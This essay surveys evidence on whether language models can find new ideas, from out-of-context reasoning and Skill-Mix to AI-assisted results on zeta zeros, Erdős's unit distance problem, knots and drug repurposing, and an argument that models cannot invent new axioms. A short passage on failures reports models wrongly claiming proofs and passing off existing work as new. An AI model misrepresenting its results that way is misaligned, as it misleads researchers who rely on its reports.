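Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context. Silent linking is one example. Models can also do some of this reasoning during training, when they absorb a pattern spread over many documents.

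Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can combine information spread across their training documents in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one of five tasks, they trained a model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a mystery city labelled only with a code number. No document identified the mystery city. After training, the model could name the city, Paris, and answer other questions about it, without the documents in its context or any written reasoning. In another task, the training documents contained individual input-output pairs from an unknown function, and the model could then write a definition of the function. Such inference was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

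The model found a single explanation for many separate observations, which is more than joining two stated facts. However, it already had a concept of Paris and the vocabulary to define the functions. To test whether models can form a concept of a new kind of object this way, researchers would need scattered evidence whose best explanation has no name in any text.

### Combinations that nobody has written

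Skill-Mix, a test that Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks whether models can combine skills in ways that were not in their training text. A set number of skills is drawn at random from a list of about a hundred, which includes metaphor, self-serving bias and certain forms of argument. The model must then use all of them in a few sentences on a given topic. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time.

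The test relies on a counting argument. The number of ways to choose k skills from N is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

which grows very quickly with k:

| Skills taken at a time | From 100 skills | From 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 166 million |
| 4 | about 3.9 million | about 41 billion |
| 5 | about 75 million | about 8.3 trillion |

Suppose a model's training text has 15 trillion tokens, or 300 billion passages of 50 tokens each. If there are 1,000 skills, the passages would cover less than 4 percent of the possible sets of five, even if every passage showed a different set. If each set can also go with any of 100 topics, the passages would cover less than 0.04 percent of the combinations. A model that succeeds on most requests for a random combination of five skills and a topic must therefore be writing combinations that were not in its training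 text.

With only 100 skills, there are 75 million sets of five, far fewer than the 300 billion passages in the training text. Most combinations of a set and a topic would still be missing because the skills are rare. Suppose each skill appears in one passage in 100, the topic appears in one in 1,000, and all of these are independent. A particular set of five skills on a particular topic would then appear in one passage in 10 trillion, or on average 0.03 times in the whole training text, so about 97 percent of the combinations would never appear. This is only a rough estimate, because real skills are not independent. For example, a writer who uses one rhetorical device is likely to use others.

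Skill-Mix is good evidence that models can do more than repeat combinations from their training text. But producing something absent from that text can be easy. A simple program can multiply two 20-digit numbers, and almost any such multiplication is new too. The prompt also tells the model which skills to combine, so the test does not show that the model would have thought to combine them. And a model can pass by putting one skill in each sentence without relating the skills in any interesting way, which is close to what Boden meant by shaking marbles in a bag.

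### Novelty against usefulness

In *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues scored combinations of concepts for both novelty and usefulness. They built an artificial network of concepts joined by links labeled with letters, and trained models on one link at a time. They then tested the models by naming two concepts and asking for a path between them. Many prompts added conditions, such as using a link labeled *c* and avoiding any labeled *f*. These conditions stand for practical requirements. For example, a research plan should include a proper comparison and avoid unrealistic assumptions.

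The novelty of a path with h links is

N = α₁h + α₂S

where S is the average surprise of its labels (minus the logarithm of each label's frequency) and the researchers choose the constants α₁ and α₂. Usefulness is zero if the path is invalid or breaks a condition, and otherwise it increases with the number of conditions. The creativity score is novelty times usefulness, averaged over the prompts. With all constants set to 1, a path of three links whose labels have frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a novelty of 3 + 1.39 = 4.39. If it meets one requirement and one prohibition, its usefulness is 2 × 2 = 4, so it scores about 17.5.

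The models had about 1 million, 10 million or 100 million parameters. Larger models and more training gave higher scores, and the best 100-million-parameter models had around eight layers. But at every size, the paths became less novel as the number of conditions grew. Schapiro and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the long-term creative potential of current language models.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. The largest model was tiny by current standards, and the models had to produce each path from memory without drafting or checking it. One of the researchers, Lav Varshney, had already proved that novelty and usefulness conflict in combinational creativity generally, so people should face the same trade-off.

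### A random source of inspiration

People seem to face a trade-off between originality and feasibility too. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (previously titled *Serendipity by Design*), Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) found that more original product ideas were usually less feasible, whether people or models had thought of them. Across all the ideas, the correlation was −0.74.

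In one study, 140 people and seven models invented features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a car. In the first condition, each product came with a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or an orchestra, and the participant had to turn a property of the source into a feature. In the second, the participant identified an unmet need and proposed a solution. People and models each produced 700 ideas per condition, 2,800 in all. OpenAI's o3 rewrote every idea in a similar style, and about 1,000 other people rated the rewritten ideas from 1 to 5.

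The random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. It did not help the models overall, but their ideas were already more original than people's. With a random source, the best two models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 3.83 and 3.76. These two benefited when the source was very different from the product. Across all pairs, their originality was only 0.02 points higher than in the unmet-need condition, which could easily be chance. The gain was 0.12 points for the most distant half of the pairs and 0.24 for the most distant tenth.

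Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps only if it takes someone beyond the ideas they would have reached anyway. A person encounters at most about 1.7 billion words by age 60, while three of the models had trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens. Models may therefore reach a wide range of ideas without being given a source, and may need a more unusual one to benefit.

The models also used the sources differently than people did. When the source was a pickle and the product was a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint. Models more often borrowed how something worked, such as tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. The first author scored all 1,400 ideas inspired by a source and found that models mostly transferred structure and function, while people mostly transferred appearance. Only one person did the scoring, and nobody built any of the products, but the result suggests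 that models can find a sensible link between two unrelated things when someone gives them both.

### Why the two halves may never meet

Outside an experiment, something has to bring the two ideas together. In 1941 the engineer George de Mestral found burrs stuck to his dog's fur after a hike. He saw tiny hooks on them under a microscope and went on to invent Velcro. A language model trained on everything written by 1940 would have contained information about both burrs and fasteners. But a question about fasteners would mostly have activated information about buttons, zips and whatever else people discussed with fasteners, and the information about burrs would probably have gone unused.

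Training may not combine separate pieces of knowledge either. In *Connecting the Dots*, working out that the mystery city was Paris helped the model predict the distances in all the documents. A connection that nobody has noticed usually doesn't help a model predict existing text, so training on that text does little to make the model form it.

A model could instead go through all the pairs, but n ideas make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Writing 1,000 tokens about each pair of a million ideas would produce 500 trillion tokens, around 30 times the training text of the open models in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Almost all of it would be worthless. Going through sets of three would be far less practical, since a million ideas make about 170 quadrillion of them.

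People also miss connections between things they know. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that nature does something similar. So a model that has never connected two facts it knows may still be able to connect them.

Gwern's background loop, which draws random pairs of ideas and keeps the promising ones, is meant to supply the missing trigger. He thinks pairs may be enough, because a good combination of two ideas goes back into the store and can later combine with a third. The loop would also have to revisit old pairs, since one that looked useless can become interesting once the system has learned something else. Restricting the loop to ideas that seem relevant would save money, but might remove the distant connections that make the search worthwhile.

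Gwern calls the extra expense a "daydreaming tax". Using the human brain as a rough guide, he guesses that it could make a model's work up to 20 times as expensive. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects most customers to be researchers and autonomous agents. AI companies could also run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

The loop depends on a critic that can recognize a good idea, and this may be harder than paying for the search. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, or 500,000 out of 500 billion. If the critic accepts all of these and 1 percent of the rest, it will pass about 5 billion worthless ideas, or 10,000 for every good one. Gwern himself worries that such a search would find bad ideas that the critic mistakes for good ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject false proofs almost perfectly, but it doesn't test whether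 a theorem is interesting.

Starting with a specific problem makes the search much smaller. Comparing one problem with each of a million ideas takes a million comparisons, while comparing every pair of ideas takes 500 billion. At 1,000 tokens each, a million comparisons would take a billion tokens. The team of Claude agents that worked on the bound related to the Riemann hypothesis wrote 31 million tokens in a day and a half. At that rate, the team would need about seven weeks to make the comparisons.

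## Connections between fields that models have found

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that two groups of researchers can each have part of the answer to a question without either group knowing the whole answer. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Medical papers had reported that these patients often have thick blood and sticky platelets. Nutrition papers had reported that fish oil thins blood, makes platelets less sticky, and relaxes blood vessels. The two sets of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil. He suggested it in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in a controlled trial of 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's by itself,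 but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

Swanson's link answers a two-hop question, like the one about John Lennon's spouse, but one that nobody had asked. Models have now found connections that take far more than two steps, and the best-documented ones are in mathematics.

### Two thirds of the zeros

According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for prime numbers lie on a single vertical line, the critical line. Unable to prove this, mathematicians tried to prove that at least some share of these zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974 and Brian Conrey reached two fifths in 1989. The record before 2026 was five twelfths, or just over 41.6 percent, which Pratt, Robles and colleagues proved in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version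 of Claude had raised it to 67.2 percent.

Claude did not get there by improving the method behind the earlier records. It joined two other lines of work.

The first began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery studied the spacing of the zeros on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero can be repeated, as 1 is a double solution of (x − 1)² = 0, and Montgomery wanted to know how many zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. Suppose a stretch of the line has N zeros counting repeats, and a zero at a given place occurs m times. A calculation with prime numbers shows that the squares m² add up to at most about 4N/3. A simple zero has m² = 1, and a repeated zero has m² of at least 2m. If s is the number of simple zeros, it follows that

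Σm² ≥ 2N − s

With 600 zeros, the squares add up to at most 800, so s is at least 1,200 − 800 = 400, or two thirds.

Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis only to treat a sum over the zeros as a sum of positive terms. Farzad Aryan, followed by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the underlying formula holds without the hypothesis. In *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (2025), Goldston and Suriajaya proved that two thirds of the zeros are on the line if all of them are extremely near it, and asked what would follow if someone removed the last obstacle. Mathematicians in the field had paid little attention to this work. On *The Dan Goldston Website* (2025), Goldston recalled that referees had quickly rejected two related papers, mainly because the results were easy to state and the proofs were short.

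The second line of work began with André Weil, who in 1952 found a formula that mathematicians can calculate from either the zeros or the primes. They can use it to build a matrix from the primes alone and then learn about the zeros from the matrix's eigenvalues. A zero on the line adds a positive part to the matrix. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair adds one positive part and one negative part. In 2000 Enrico Bombieri observed that the number of negative eigenvalues therefore equals the number of pairs off the line.

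Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, connects the two with a short inequality about matrices. Let P be the part of the matrix that comes from simple zeros on the line, and Q the rest. The rank of P, which is the number of independent directions in it, cannot be larger than the number of those zeros. If Q has at most b positive eigenvalues, then

rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

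Here tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, and ‖P + Q‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the whole matrix. Apart from small errors, tr P + tr Q equals N, the squares add up to 4N/3, and tr P + 2b is at most N. Putting these in gives

rank P ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3

For 600 zeros, that is 2,400 − 1,200 − 800 = 400, the number Montgomery got, but without assuming anything about where the zeros are. A better test function raises the share from 66.7 to 67.2 percent.

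Most of the search that led to this result failed. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and this time it directed about 60 subagents. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account that Claude wrote from its own logs, sorts the subagents by what they contributed. Thirty made failed or unused attempts on the hypothesis, thirteen checked other subagents' work, and two produced the core ideas. Nothing from the 650 earlier ideas went into the proof.

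One of the failures proved useful, though. A subagent had tried to build an object that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, but a matrix it was using had dozens of negative eigenvalues where it needed none. When Sumner asked for more ideas twelve hours later, the Claude instance directing the search suggested that if negative eigenvalues correspond to zeros off the critical line, limiting the number of those eigenvalues would also limit the number of those zeros. It gave the idea to a new subagent, which found that the properly defined matrix had no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, so counting them was useless. The subagent counted the positive ones instead, and within three and a half hours of starting it had an argument that at least half the zeros are on the critical line.

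In Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, a transcript of that run, the subagent's list of ways the result might be wrong begins with "Too strong to be new". The directing instance replied that "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the proof to three more subagents, telling each to find an error. They found one gap, and one of them proposed the repair. Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". A second subagent did so by finding the inequality above, although its instructions had recommended a different approach.

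The episode shows one way to connect two distant ideas without going through billions of random pairs. A failed attempt had left a specific obstacle in the context, and that obstacle made certain stored knowledge relevant. The subagent that reached one half had no internet access and recalled the theorem of Baluyot and colleagues from its weights. Other subagents looked up the paper only later and discovered that Goldston and Suriajaya had posed the question.

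Conrey and Goldston read the paper before Anthropic announced it, and a computer has checked a version of the proof in Lean. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem "was in need of a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). He saw no way to get from such methods to a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, in Plus Maths, discusses a later AI-assisted proof of the full hypothesis, which has made the 67.2 percent bound obsolete.

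On the scale of four grades, Claude's result is a new combination, and a very good one, but not a new concept. Weil's matrix, the count of its negative eigenvalues and Montgomery's sum of squares were all known. Claude added a way to use them together and a named inequality with a proof of a few lines. The field may not need these additions, because Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, obtained the same bounds by replacing all the matrices with a single inequality and applying Montgomery's theorem directly. He also proved two things that Claude had not, including that at least 88.76 percent of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully because they want to know how it came to be there.

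### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid does better if one chooses a different distance to count. Among points with whole-number coordinates, each has 12 others at distance 5, such as the point 5 to the right or the point 3 to the right and 4 up. At distance √325 each has 24. Shrinking a large grid until that distance equals 1 therefore gives nearly 12n pairs. By choosing better distances as the grid grows, Erdős reached

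n^(1 + C/log log n)

for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, though very slowly. Erdős believed that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), so there was plenty of room for him to be wrong.

He was wrong. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder, this means about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, on top of the expected doubling.

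The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which studies systems of numbers that extend the ordinary ones. Erdős's grid already contains the simplest example. If the point a to the right and b up stands for the number a + bi, where i² = −1, then the grid points form a system called the Gaussian integers. These numbers can be multiplied and split into prime factors, and the way they factor determines how many grid points lie at a given distance.

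Larger systems, called number fields, have more room. In the ones the proof uses, each number has a position in f different planes at once. The construction takes all the numbers within a fixed distance of a center in every plane, and then looks at only one of the planes. If the difference between two numbers has length 1 in every plane, their points are one unit apart in that plane too. Suppose the number of points is n = A^f, and each has on average B^f others at distance 1, where B is greater than 1. The number of pairs is then

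½ × A^f × B^f = ½ × n^(1 + log B / log A)

The extra exponent, log B / log A, does not depend on f, so it stays the same as f and n grow, which Erdős thought impossible.

A and B are hard to keep fixed because number fields usually become more complicated as f grows, and the added complication can cancel the gain. The model used infinite class field towers, which Golod and Shafarevich had shown to exist in the 1960s. These are endless sequences of number fields, each inside the next, whose complexity grows only at a controlled rate. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model's proof and includes a worked example with an extra exponent of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

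In these remarks, nine mathematicians also discuss why people had missed the counterexample. Most of them had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right. Sawin points out that even someone who wanted a counterexample would have been discouraged. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger regions of it. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The gain appears only if the region stays fixed and the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

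The proof uses older ideas. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers to build error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres in high dimensions. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had a similar counting argument. Alon and colleagues consider two parts novel, letting the degree of the field go to infinity in this problem and the two lemmas that make this work.

Mathematicians disagree somewhat about how much credit the result deserves. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers was relieved that it was a counterexample and not a proof, but he would have recommended it to one of the best journals without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one for as long as they spent studying the model's solution. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring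 them together or make them look. Her estimate is hard to check because the experts have now seen the answer. If she is right, the model's main advantage was that it could spend a long time trying to prove something most people thought was false.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues have since used similar techniques to settle another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. He was more reserved about the unit distance proof itself, saying it shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but introduces no powerful new geometric tool of the kind that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have needed.

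### Links that people can test and links they must build

In both cases, mathematicians could already compare the two sides. Weil had connected his formula to the zeros, and Erdős's grid had long been interpreted as Gaussian integers. The models had to identify these connections as promising and then do the difficult work of developing them.

Sometimes two fields have no existing link to follow. Before Descartes and Fermat introduced coordinates, nobody could ask whether a curve matched an equation, because no procedure turned one into the other. Galois faced a similar problem when he assigned a group to each equation. Making this sort of connection requires inventing a way to compare the two things, and that is often a new concept.

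In the 2021 project described in *Advancing Mathematics by Guiding Human Intuition with AI*, Davies and colleagues at DeepMind studied knots with the Oxford mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and there are several ways to describe one with numbers. Some numbers measure the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Another, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Mathematicians knew of little connection between the two kinds, but they could calculate both for the same knot, so they had plenty of examples to compare.

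The team trained a neural network, not a language model, to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did far better than chance, so there had to be a relationship. The researchers then examined which measurements affected the prediction most, and found that three of them did nearly all the work. At this point the network's contribution ended. Juhász and Lackenby combined the three measurements into a single new quantity, which they called the natural slope, and guessed that it is about twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume. That guess was false. They found counterexamples, added a correction and proved that

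|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj⁻³

where σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume, and inj measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. The natural slope is a new defined term in the sense of the four grades, and people defined it. The network had shown them where a definition was worth making.

In a similar division of labor, a language model has helped produce a pattern that mathematicians then recognized. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, five mathematicians describe using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and improves them by evolutionary search. They wanted to maximize a measure of the complexity of a network of permutations, which are the different orders that a deck of cards can have. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines, and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five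 when the number of cards was a power of two. When the team worked out what these few lines did, they found that the networks formed hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of cubes. They had not asked for hypercubes, and Geordie Williamson said that the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

François Charton, who develops AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, described this boundary in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). He said that models can discover surprising relations that may lead to a theoretical breakthrough, but that the breakthrough still depends on a mathematician, and that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". He said this in May, days after the unit distance result. The zeta result three months later weakens his claim that a breakthrough depends on a mathematician,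 because Claude found the relation, the inequality and the proof without a mathematician's help. It doesn't affect his claim about theory building, because Claude made a short connection between two things that people already knew how to compare.

### Cases from biology and medicine

In mathematics, a proof settles whether a connection is real, while in biology researchers have to test it in a laboratory. It can also be hard to show that a connection in biology had not already been published.

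José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that use viruses to spread among bacteria. One kind turns up in many bacterial species. Their experiments showed that this DNA packs itself into its own shell and then attaches tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach many species. In early 2025, before publishing this result, they asked Google's AI co-scientist how the DNA reaches so many species. The co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Its top-ranked answer was that the DNA uses tails from a wide range of viruses.

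This is an impressive match with an experiment the system could not have read about. However, the same laboratory had already reported, in the title of a 2023 paper, that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails. The system correctly added that they steal tails from the viruses of several species. The researchers had needed years of work to establish this, but it was a much smaller step than the first headlines implied.

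Guan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked the AI co-scientist for new ways to treat scarring of the liver. It proposed three types of drug, all affecting how cells switch genes on and off. The researchers then tested them on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and two of the three reduced scarring. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, was already approved as a cancer treatment. Two other targets that a researcher had picked himself did not work.

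Here too, earlier papers had come close to making the connection. A 1999 study had found that a drug of the same type as vorinostat stops rat liver cells from turning into the cells that make scar tissue. The second successful type of drug blocks a protein called BRD4, and in 2015 Ding and colleagues had published *BRD4 Is a Novel Therapeutic Target for Liver Fibrosis*. The system had picked promising candidates out of a huge literature, and in one small comparison it did so better than an expert. That is valuable, but it differs from Swanson's achievement because he had found no paper that made the link. Neither result yet shows that the drugs help patients.

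### Failures and rediscoveries

These examples are selected successes, so they don't show how often models succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In the remarks on the unit distance proof, Wood similarly says that the result doesn't show all the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She also worries that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

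A few projects report their failures as well as their successes. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each without being experts in many of the fields. Another way to avoid selective reporting is to set the problems in advance. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any training data. AI systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

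Anthropic published the failed attempts along with the zeta result, and they suggest that hundreds of bad ideas may be normal for each good connection. Human researchers have bad ideas too, but nobody publishes a count of them, so it is hard to say whether the model's success rate was low. A model can get through 650 failures in days, which would take a mathematician years.

Rediscovery is a subtler problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found the solutions in already published papers, and Weil withdrew the claim. The retrieval was still useful, and Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, calls ChatGPT fantastic at finding references that an ordinary search misses.

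Models can also present an existing idea as new. For *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-generated research documents for copying. The experts judged that 24 percent either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who are not looking for copying may well miss it because the wording is new.

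Missing citations are hard to interpret when a model writes the proof. The unit distance proof did not properly cite several closely related ideas. Wood observes that if a person had written it, colleagues would assume the person did not know the earlier work and had come up with the ideas independently. But a model has in some sense read all of that work. Nobody can tell from the proof alone whether the model worked out a step or recalled it, and OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine. There is stronger evidence that the zeta argument was not recalled. Claude's subagents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already proved the result, and the specialists who read the proof, including one who had posed the question, did not recognize the argument.

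Ideas can also seem better before anyone tries them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers in language processing and a model write research ideas on the same topics. They put all the ideas into the same format and style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing whether a person or the model wrote each one. The raters found the model's ideas more novel than the human ones, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

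The same three researchers then tested whether this held up in practice. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human or the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed, again without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell for both groups, but they fell significantly more for the model's ideas on every measure, including novelty. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Carrying out an idea exposes weaknesses that are hard to see in a two-page proposal, such as an experiment that needs data nobody has, or a new method that performs worse than existing ones.

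The model in these studies dates from 2024 and could not test its own suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. It is more useful for judging how far to trust expert ratings. If experts cannot tell from a proposal whether a novel idea will work, their ratings of novelty are weak evidence that a model has found a real connection. The zeta and unit distance results are stronger evidence because the models supplied proofs as well as ideas.

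## The argument that models cannot invent axioms without experience of the world

None of the connections that models have found has changed the basic assumptions of a field. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are "structurally incapable" of making such a change. He released the paper in January and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. He claims that models can never do this, so his claim depends on an argument about how they work.

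Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A scientist begins with sense experience, jumps from it to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from the axioms and compares them with experience. The argument has six premises:

1. A fundamentally new theory needs new axioms.
2. Nobody can deduce these axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
3. Nobody can induce them from data that already fit the old theory.
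4. They must therefore come from a third kind of inference, abduction.
5. The abduction that produces new axioms relies on simulated physical experience.
6. Language models have no such experience.

It follows that language models cannot produce such axioms. Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to new rules, the last of the four grades of novelty, and not to concepts such as groups, which needed no new axioms.

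### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three kinds of inference by how they arrange a rule, a case and a result. His own example was a bag of beans:

| Inference | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. Case: these beans came from this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
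| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Someone who has drawn only white beans from a bag may infer by induction that all the beans in it are white, but the next handful might contain a black one. Someone who finds white beans on a table may infer by abduction that they came from that bag, but they might have come from another.

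In the table, abduction leads to a case, and the rule is already known. Zahavy's definition also allows it to lead to "a new Rule", and his argument depends on that addition. Attempts to explain Mercury's orbit show the difference. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Urbain Le Verrier used ordinary abduction when he kept Newton's rule and inferred a new case, an unseen planet that others named Vulcan. The planet does not exist, and Einstein explained the excess by changing the rule.

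According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can do ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. But he denies that they can do "manipulative abduction", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by acting on something, physically or in imagination.

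### How Einstein reached general relativity

Newton's theory had almost no errors left to correct, and the only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. In the theory, a body's gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it, and its inertial mass determines how strongly it resists acceleration. All bodies fall equally fast only if the two masses are equal. Newton confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand using pendulums, and Loránd Eötvös later confirmed it to one part in a billion.

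In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory about observers who move at constant velocity. He realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, because anything the person dropped would fall alongside. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall equally fast. Einstein concluded that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish acceleration from gravity, which is called the equivalence principle.

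The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose a flash of light crosses a box 3 meters wide, which takes 10⁻⁸ seconds. If the box accelerates at 9.8 meters per second squared, it moves

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ meters

further than it would have at constant speed. To the physicist, the light has therefore curved downward by less than the width of a proton. If gravity is indistinguishable from acceleration, gravity must bend light too.

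The rest took eight years. Norton's *Einstein for Everyone* calls Einstein's path "more tortured and more fallible" than the tidy route in textbooks. In 1912 Einstein realized he needed the mathematics of curvature, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with it. They found the right tool, the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes how a space curves at each point. From it they derived a candidate for the left side of the final equations.

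The new equations had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein and Grossmann concluded that their candidate failed this test, but Norton explains that the test was wrong because they had assumed that space is flat under those conditions, which is false in the finished theory. Renn, in *Standing on the Shoulders of a Dwarf*, notes that Einstein had written down the correct equations in approximate form in 1912 and discarded them.

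In 1913 he and Grossmann instead published equations that Janssen and Renn trace to a "physical strategy". Einstein had modeled them on Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism and made sure that they conserved energy and momentum. They did not keep the same form for all observers, as he had wanted. By the summer of 1915 he knew that they also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation. That November he submitted four papers in four weeks. The third predicted Mercury's orbit correctly, and the fourth contained the final equations:

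R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, the right side describes the matter and energy in it, and the constant κ relates the two. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's team measured the bending of starlight near the Sun and found that it agreed with the theory.

Zahavy regards the work from 1913 to 1915 as mostly deduction, which models do well. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that current systems could find mistakes like the one from 1913 by leaving out assumptions and checking what follows. This is a large concession, because it means a model can correct the foundations of a theory by removing a false assumption. Only inventing new assumptions would then require a jump, and Zahavy's main example is the equivalence principle.

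### Discovery as compression

Zahavy mainly argues against a theory of discovery by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that observers find data interesting while they are learning to describe it more briefly. For example, a record of falling objects might take up 10,000 bits. An observer who finds a law might need 200 bits for the law and 1,000 for the small deviations from it, saving 8,800 bits. This saving is the observer's reward, and the record is boring afterwards because it offers no further saving.

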